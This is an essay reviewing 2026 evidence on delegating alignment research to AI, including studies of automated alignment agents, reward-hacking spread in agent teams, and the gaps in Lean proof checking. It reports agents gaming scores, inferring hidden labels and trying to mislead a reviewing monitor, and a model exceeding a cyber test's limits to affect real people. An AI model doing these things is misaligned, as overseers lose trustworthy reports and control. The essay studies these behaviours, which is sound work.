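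Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI must be better at alignment than the best humans before it is of any real use, and that it would become dangerous before reaching that level. Clymer thinks AI becomes useful at the level of a competent researcher, when thousands of copies might be able to take over but may not be motivated to. His plan can therefore tolerate some danger, as long as the first system is trustworthy. Christiano's hope depends more on AI being useful while it is weak.

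By late 2026, AI had been useful for parts of alignment research for some time without causing a global catastrophe. This shows that AI can give modest help without being too dangerous, which Yudkowsky and Soares had never denied. They accept that a fairly unintelligent AI can help with interpretability. A better test would be whether AI could do something that only exceptional people could do before, and still not be dangerous.

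### Mathematics without a takeover

In 2026 general models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with no known loss of control during that work. Supporters of delegation can reasonably count this in their favour. The argument that follows is an inference from both sides' earlier positions, not a report of their responses to the results.

Barnett and Gillen listed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, alongside the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, as an example of hard, original science. They argued that an AI able to do such work would keep pursuing outcomes despite unforeseen obstacles, which would be enough to cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong. AI has now done comparable mathematics without causing a catastrophe. Either the models' goals are good enough, or they can do this work without pursuing outcomes in a dangerous way, or they are still too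 weak in other respects to do much harm. Each explanation would help the delegation plan to some extent, though the last helps only while it remains true.

A pessimist can reply that mathematics is a special case because proofs can be checked mechanically. Developers can train a model on whether its proofs are correct, and they can check new proofs without trusting the model. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would immediately make that his main line of research. He thought an AI might manage it by memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns and searching very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But he didn't think proving a theorem had much in common with "help us solve alignment".

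Pessimists gave this reply before the event, which makes it more convincing, but it doesn't fit 2026 perfectly. Yudkowsky was imagining a specialised mathematician that had learned by practising against itself, and he was much more nervous about anything at Einstein's level. The systems that solved the famous problems were general models, which could also write software and discuss human psychology. If he was right that abilities come in bundles, these models should have been more worrying than his imaginary theorem-prover, but they got remarkably far in mathematics without yet becoming able to take over.

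Danger also depends on abilities that mathematics doesn't use much. To take over, an AI would probably have to break into computers, persuade or deceive people, obtain money and hardware, and pursue a plan for a long time without anyone noticing. So results in mathematics show that, for problems with a checker, $u$ may be lower than pessimists feared, but they provide little evidence about $d$.

Results from other kinds of work were less reassuring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating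 dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) called this one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had introduced monitoring during each run and tighter controls on internet access.

In these incidents, AI that is good at reaching an outcome went past a limit its operators had in mind, which looks a lot like what Barnett and Gillen were worried about. The incidents also fit Christiano's view, because the failures came early, people found out about them, and the Institute was able to improve its security. Neither side should say that the same models were safe in 2026 because they had behaved well as mathematicians.

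### Safe because it is weak

The clearest outside judgement on why these models hadn't done greater harm comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of its models in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" (roughly, great skill at doing harm unnoticed). It also claims that Anthropic's tests are very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic admits that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may realise they are being tested more often than it thinks.

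Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed parts of it, but did neither.

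This is good news about the present for anyone who hopes to use AI while it is weak. It is less good for the rest of the plan, because limited capability is the one safeguard that developers are working hard to remove. With made-up numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 1% chance that it is capable of a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop one. If these are independent, the risk is

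$$0.20 \times 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.1\%.$$

Now suppose the next model is no better aligned or guarded, but has a 50% chance of being capable enough. The risk rises fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%. Developers who had seen only the first figure might easily have credited their alignment methods for that low risk.

In November METR published a second review, this time about AI that automates research and development, with much more access to Anthropic's private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Leike pointed out in 2022 that an AI able to do alignment research could probably do other AI research too. The ability required for the delegation plan is therefore close to one that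 Anthropic treats as a warning sign.

A developer who wants AI that is useful but not dangerous has to know how capable it can become before it is dangerous, and that is getting harder to determine. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening.

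Barnett and Gillen explained why tests for dangerous abilities can be inconclusive. Suppose developers train a model to find security holes to see whether it can. If it succeeds, it may have been hiding the ability, or the training may have taught it something new. If it fails, it may be harmless, or the training may not have been good enough to bring the ability out. In 2021, Yudkowsky advised raising an AI's abilities slowly and no further than the task required. Most supporters of delegation could accept that advice, but developers can follow it only if they can tell how capable the AI already is.

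## What experiments with automated alignment researchers have shown

By late 2026 the two sides had some experimental evidence to draw on when arguing about automated alignment researchers. Anthropic had twice given teams of AI agents an alignment problem, let them work with little human direction, and published the results, including how the agents cheated. Two further studies, both from November 2026, examined how AI agents behave in teams, which matters because the delegation plan would use very large numbers of them.

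### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment gave Anthropic's agents a problem from OpenAI's old Superalignment team. Jan Leike, who had led that team, was one of the researchers who set it. The problem concerns how people could train AI that is smarter than they are, which they may one day have to do. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they use a small, weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, many of them incorrectly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Ideally, the strong model learns the task without learning the mistakes.

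Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}$$

The weak baseline is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the gap between them that the strong model closes when it learns from the weak model instead. If the baseline is 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model reaches 65% after learning from the weak one, the PGR is $(65-60)/(80-60)$, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

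*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. The student had to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. Each agent had its own workspace, could share findings and code with the others, and could send its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Nobody told the agents how to do the research.

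Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. In the made-up example, those scores correspond to students who are right 64.6% and 79.4% of the time.

The comparison slightly favors the agents, because the two people were adjusting known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the people worked eight-hour days, they also spent only about 112 hours in total. But an agent-hour cost about $22, so the agents would have been good value even if they had needed several times as long. A more serious problem is that the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked. This in effect made the final test part of the search, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

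The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, measured how well each label fitted the way the strong model grouped the texts, and trained mainly on the examples that fitted best. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", but they could still follow it. They say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have. That supports Christiano's claim that checking is much easier than generating, though here the server had already done most of the checking.

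People made one useful contribution with little effort, which was to add variety. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did less well, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's worry that copies of one model reason too similarly, but it also suggests that developers can sometimes reduce the problem with a sentence or two of instructions. Telling the agents to follow fixed steps made them do worse.

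### An answer key that nobody would have

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematics and code, allowing some retuning but no changes to the methods themselves. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human score on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

The last result is worrying for anyone who wants to use such methods on a superintelligence. Wen and colleagues had correct labels for the code problems, so they knew that the second method had failed. People supervising a superintelligence would have no correct labels, so they couldn't calculate a PGR or tell which of the two methods had failed.

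A good theory of when each method works would help. Wen and colleagues offer a partial one. The failed method relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. But they gave this explanation after seeing the result, and it would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict which methods would carry over.

The agents' work was also of little use to Anthropic at first. When the company tried one of their methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gave this failure as much prominence as the success. The failure is real but narrow. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, while the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues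 tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's own opinion, and they suspect this was the problem. They also concede that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

The agents sometimes cheated. They found accidental patterns in the data that gave away the right answers, reran the same method with different random settings and kept the luckiest result, and used the returned scores to work out some of the hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

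Anthropic says it detected these entries and disqualified them. That is reassuring about the published score, but less so about automated research in general, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on the harder test problems that the researchers had set aside to catch them. A developer who relied on that safeguard alone would have mistaken those shortcuts for discoveries. Wen and colleagues therefore used chat for the main search, because shortcuts were harder to find there, and they recommend testing every method on entirely new data.

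### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from a stand-in for a future problem to faults that models have now (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They picked ten faults, including deception, flattery, making things up, seeking power and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, they chose a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) that had it. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to train the fault away.

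An agent began each attempt by reading a survey of earlier research and the results so far. It wrote a short paper describing its method before testing it, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the small model, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

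The score resembles PGR, with the untrained model as the baseline and a perfect mark as the ceiling. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would average 50% in the ordinary way, but its geometric mean is

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3.$$

If a method achieved nothing on even one test, its total score was zero.

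The agents' best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a task's grading). For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents didn't know existed. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in conversations where another AI invented new situations to try to make the model misbehave. Using several tests seems to have been important, because agents that optimised for a single test found methods that didn't generalise.

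This is stronger evidence than the April study, since the improvements held up across several changes of setting. Pessimists could still point out that a model with two billion parameters is far too weak to scheme, and that the largest model in these transfer tests had only 14 billion. Chen and colleagues also ran searches directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, which are still small by the standards of late 2026, and report that the agents reduced all ten faults together.

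The methods may also have had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and Anthropic announced that the accepted ones worked "without degrading capabilities". But the web version by Chen and colleagues reports that the models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error for its own test, which could reliably catch only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. If every change were just noise, though, the chance that all ten would go down is

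$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001.$$

That figure treats the cases as independent, but they share the same 200 prompts and some share a starting model. Even so, the methods probably do have a small negative effect. Someone reading the ten results one at a time would have passed them all.

### Agents against experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. After Chen and colleagues excluded human ideas that damaged the model's abilities, none of the remaining ones scored above zero on three of the seven faults.

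The agents had a large advantage because they could see their scores and try again. Their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people submitted an idea and never got to improve it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. Anthropic's chart for deception makes the gap look especially wide, with 85% for the agents against 20% for people, because it averages the best method from each agent run but all six human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

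In a second, more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues gave the agents one human idea at the start of each of 30 new runs. These runs did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Hubinger argued that people who haven't worked on a problem won't know what to ask an AI researcher to do, but for these ten faults, giving the agents good tests was apparently enough.

The agents also had a survey of earlier research to draw on. When fixing flattery, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-flattering answers. For power-seeking, 95% used variants of another standard method. Removing the survey lowered the agents' score for fixing flattery by almost nine points, though this comes from single runs. The agents mostly took published ideas and improved them through persistent trial and error, which is useful and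 resembles plenty of human research. But Yudkowsky's complaint is that the ideas needed to align superintelligence haven't been published yet.

The agents cheated less often than one might expect from the April study. After the runs, a monitor based on Opus 4.8 read the records of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In ten, it built training data to imitate the tests, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 attempts produced a winning method.

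The 2.4% figure is the share of attempts in which one copy of Opus 4.8 caught another cheating. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that this was most of the cheating, because the model's reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that this might not hold for future models. The eight that tried to mislead the reviewer are the most relevant to this dispute. They seem to have aimed only for a better score, so they weren't schemers in the pessimists' sense. But they already treated human safeguards as an obstacle and wrote down how they planned to get round them.

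### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The last part of the August study comes closest to the chain of successors Clymer envisions. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's alignment training. On one index of general ability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults together without making the model refuse harmless requests or get better at noticing when it was being tested. It could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

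In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 datasets. The best one contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through full alignment training, closed 72%.

In less than three days, a model did most of the measurable alignment work on a slightly more capable successor. A few years earlier this was only a proposal, so supporters of the plan have reason to be pleased. The result should be discounted somewhat, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated conversation that produced the final score, whereas Anthropic's own training had many other aims, such as preventing faults that aren't among the ten. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't apply to alignment overall, and that nobody has tested whether the improvement would survive heavy training on other tasks.

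The experiment also covers only one step from teacher to student. Chen and colleagues mainly compare the student with the released Opus 4.8, which doesn't show whether it was better aligned than its teacher, Sonnet 5, as Clymer's basin would require. The test over several generations that one of Clymer's readers proposed would be more informative.

### Cheating spreads

In both Anthropic experiments the agents read one another's work, which seems to have helped. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing each other's results, the share of the flattery gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%, again in single runs. Agents can also learn bad habits from one another's work.

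In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any problem they couldn't solve. Working alone, agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time. In teams, an agent could open a record of its teammates' code, in which a program had marked anything that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

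In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents seem to have taken it as a hint about what the team really wanted, even though the rule against cheating was still there.

Vaid had an AI reviewer read the agents' code, and it let through only one cheat in 172. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who saw it cheated anyway, perhaps because it showed them a method that worked. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

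Honest agents could slow this down if they spoke up early. When one posted a warning before the system had accepted the cheat, 20% of its teammates cheated. When the warning came after the system had accepted it, 82% did. Cheating also faded fairly easily. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem within the same conversation, but a fresh agent given only their notes cheated hardly more than usual. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

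The headline figures come mainly from one model, and models differed a lot. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This suggests that training can prevent the problem, which is good news for the delegation plan. It isn't yet clear how general the difference is, because Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

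Bowkis and colleagues worried about errors spreading through flawed measures of success. Vaid's results suggest that agents can also copy cheating itself because the system has rewarded it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. Chen and colleagues similarly had a monitor approve each method before it was scored, which may be one reason their agents cheated so little despite sharing a forum. In research without a reliable test, the team would have to base that approval on somebody's judgement.

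### Nobody's job

Teams can also go wrong when no agent breaks a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine based on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both with the patients it would face, so the agents had to decide how many deaths to risk to save money.

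The teams made a much worse choice than the single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught about 59 fewer out of every 100 sepsis cases than the single agent's. With two older models the difference was about 35, and with the two weakest it was five or less. On the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so teams don't always get more dangerous as models improve. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

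Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. A manager had split the work into eight parts, and each agent looked after its own. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed sick patients. Agents who did notice sometimes decided it was somebody else's problem. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. After adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points. The explanation fit the news task less well.

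Letting agents talk in group chats or review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down what safety required before dividing up the tasks. That generally brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

Clymer doubts that thousands of copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over, and nothing in these two studies contradicts that. But developers who run thousands of copies also need somebody to notice when many individually reasonable pieces of research don't add up to a safe model. In the sepsis task, no agent took responsibility for that kind of question. A safety lead could, but checking whether a program catches sepsis is fairly easy once someone thinks of doing it, while a lead agent on an alignment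 project would have the harder task of recognising whether a superintelligence is safe.

### Problems without a score

Both Anthropic studies belong about halfway up the scale of AI assistance, since people set the target and AI invented the method. Anthropic chose the first problem because it had a single, objective measure of success, and admits that most alignment problems are much less tidy. The tasks were what the UK AI Security Institute calls "crisp", whereas the pessimists' hard cases are "fuzzy" and can't be scored automatically.

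Wen and colleagues reply that solving a scored problem could also help with unscored ones. If agents found a method that reliably let a strong model learn from a weak teacher on any subject, developers could apply it to fuzzy questions, such as whether a research project is worth doing. Experienced researchers would be the weak teachers, and their judgements would be the imperfect labels. If the method worked, the AI would end up judging research better than the researchers do.

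The idea is clever and explains why they picked this problem, but it depends on the method carrying over to subjects where nobody can check it. In April, even the best method lost half its effect between chat and code. The weak teacher in the experiment also made the mistakes of a small language model, which may be quite different from those of a research field that shares a wrong assumption. A strong model can learn to ignore scattered errors more easily than errors that are always wrong in the same way.

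Researchers could test the idea without waiting for superintelligence by asking agents to predict which of several methods would work on a new kind of data. They would withhold every score until the agents had committed to their predictions, then compare the two. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar, a model that forecasts whether a research idea will succeed before anyone runs the experiment. Accurate predictions would show that AI can make some research judgements without a score to guide it, at least on questions that an experiment can settle later.

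Chen and colleagues otherwise largely agree with the critics about what comes next. They point out that agents can't work on a fault if nobody has built a test for it, either because the fault is new or because it was too minor to bother with in weaker models. They also expect harder faults to appear only over days of work, so each attempt will take much longer than 30 minutes. Like Griffin, they think alignment research could then fall behind work on making AI more capable.

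No leading pessimist seems to have replied publicly to either Anthropic study. The closest is a general remark by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). If they go well beyond that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone".

Judging by their earlier arguments, Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every number in both studies, because they never denied that AI can improve the measured behaviour of weak models. Their argument concerns what happens when there is no reliable source of right answers, and in these experiments people had supplied one. Wentworth may have more to explain, because he found in 2026 that an agent's suggestions about what to try next were mostly useless. Most of the suggestions in Anthropic's experiments were rejected too, but it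 was practical for the agents to make 150 of them because a program picked out the good ones. Wentworth would have to pick them out himself in the theoretical work he considers most important.

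## Machine-checked proofs as a form of help

Anthropic's agents did well at alignment research when a program could pick out their good ideas. Mathematicians have such a program for proofs. A small proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it is much harder to game than a test score. A proof that passes is valid whoever wrote it and whatever their motives, so people can rely on a schemer's proof, even one they could never have found and can't follow.

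Machine-checked proofs seem to answer the fears that a capable AI would mislead its users and that nobody could judge its work. Yudkowsky concluded in *AGI Ruin* that no output of an AGI is both checkable by humans and able to save the world. A formal proof is clearly checkable, so the remaining question is what a theorem could do for alignment.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs, and Lean is the one mathematicians use most. This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

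```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line is the statement that $2a + 2b = 2(a + b)$ for any natural numbers $a$ and $b$. The second line is the proof, which tells Lean to rewrite the equation using the distributive law from its library. This turns the right-hand side into $2a + 2b$, so the two sides match and nothing remains to prove. If the statement were $2a + 2b = 2ab$, which is false when both numbers are 1, Lean should reject any proof.

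Lean expands a short instruction into a fully explicit chain of logical steps and passes it to the kernel, the small program that checks them. The kernel should reject any invalid step, even if the AI that wrote the instruction and the software that interprets it make many mistakes.

Machine-checked proofs can still contain gaps, though. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that typing "sorry" in place of a proof makes Lean treat the goal as finished. Programmers use "sorry" as a placeholder, and anyone who receives a proof has to check that no instances of it remain.

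### What people still have to trust

Lean's users still have to trust the checker, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and what people meant by it.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which accepted it as valid. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it too. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the copy of nanoda was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. He reports that his team had a fix for the kernel an hour after the bug report.

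Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, drew a gloomy lesson from this, writing that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several more kernel bugs, found with the help of a cybersecurity AI. Nanoda had caught all of them. So a second checker helps, but two checkers with different bugs protect much better against accidents than against a prover that searches for a proof both will accept.

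Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Claude while it wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche's consistency proof assumes that its underlying set theory is consistent, and compiler bugs could still cause trouble. The developers therefore made a second version in another language, Rust. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Checking proofs this way is much easier than checking alignment research, because the checker is a fixed program that people can keep improving, and every proof benefits.

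Axioms are the assumptions that a proof starts from. Most Lean proofs need only three standard ones, but an author can add more. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a very short bogus proof that uses an extra axiom, which lets Lean accept the results of compiled code. By Lean's definition, cutting a piece from a string of text at an extremely distant position gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove anything. A single command lists a theorem's axioms and reveals the extra one.

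Whether the formal statement means what was intended is the hardest of these to check by machine. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ whenever $n$ is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

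Nobody could prove that version, but a true statement that is weaker than people think is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code that Buzzard discusses, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily be misled.

### Proofs that took days

Formal proof used to be far too slow for most research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, or roughly 100 lines per working day.

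In 2026 Claude wrote 13 million lines of proof in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. AI-written proofs can be wordy, and people cut one on sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Even if the Fermat proof shrank by the same proportion, Claude would have produced more than 400,000 useful lines a day.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof into Lean. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating well. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which. People occasionally suggested priorities, but Anthropic reports that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Agents wrote the intermediate theorem statements and checked one another's.

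Nobody had to trust those intermediate theorems, about 29,500 of which ended up in the proof, because if an agent stated one badly, the later steps that needed it would fail. The agents could therefore build on one another's work without the hidden errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. People only had to know that the final theorem's statement meant what they thought it did, and a program confirmed that it matched the statement in Lean's standard library.

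In October the company Axiom Math followed with a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the work revealed 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, along with many small errors. But the meaning of the final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were correct was that the proof had succeeded, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

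Both projects started from proofs that people already had. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence announced in November, was new. The theorem is that any low-degree polynomial in yes-or-no variables, with values between 0 and 1 and a reasonable amount of variation, has at least one variable with a substantial influence on the result. As PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains, it follows that quantum computers can be at most polynomially faster on random inputs. (This concerns how often they need to read the input to answer a yes-or-no question.)

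Scott Aaronson, who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis in 2009, accepted the proof before understanding it. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he did so because the proof had a Lean certificate and human experts had already gone through it. Supporters of delegation would like to be able to accept alignment research from AI in the same way.

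### An AI that may only output proofs

Yudkowsky considered this kind of help long before it was practical. In an early dialogue, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, inside three layers of simulation, and allows it only a few bits of output. Bob replies that if the AI uses those bits to tell people which of two policies is better, it can still steer them towards the worse one.

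Alice finally proposes an AI that looks for proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. The proofs would be in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. The AI sends each proof to a verifier, which outputs only 1 for valid or 0 for invalid and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might be safe but says it is now useless.

Alice suggests asking the machine about the Riemann hypothesis. Bob asks how that would save the world, and says MIRI's mathematics doesn't depend on the answer. MIRI's researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want, and most of their work is thinking up theorems. Bob estimates that the machine would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but alignment only a week or a month ahead.

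Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest the theorems too. Bob says this would make it dangerous again, because an AI that proposes a framework for building AI could hide a trick in it.

AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob was right that this wouldn't show anyone how to align a superintelligence. But people read the proofs of 2026, and the systems that wrote them weren't in sealed boxes and could do many other things. A valid proof is no evidence that the system that wrote it is safe. Before Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, he put it in a sandbox, because AI-written code can in theory delete a user's files.

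People also learn very little from the verifier's 0. An AI that wanted to hold back alignment research could deliberately fail to find a proof, and nobody could tell whether the theorem was false, too hard to prove, or inconvenient for the AI.

Yudkowsky returned to the question in his 2021 conversation with Ngo, where he imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He had to invent the aliens because he couldn't name a real theorem whose proof would achieve the same result without them. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes the passage about the aliens.

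*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* suggests other uses for mathematical provers, to refute the claim that they wouldn't help at all. Its author estimated that only two or three would be practical with systems built before the singularity, the point at which AI progress outpaces us. A commenter doubted that anyone could even state some of the problems formally without help from a strongly superhuman AI.

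### Proofs about safety

The obvious theorem to ask for is that an AI is safe. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that such proofs are the only path to guaranteed control of AGI. People wouldn't need to understand the AI, as long as it had to supply a proof of safety for every action it recommended. Machines would enforce the rule, so that, for example, DNA synthesis equipment wouldn't run without such a proof. The paper adds that even the most powerful AGI can't prove an incorrect theorem. That is true if the checker works, but the AI might prove a correct theorem about an incorrect description of the world.

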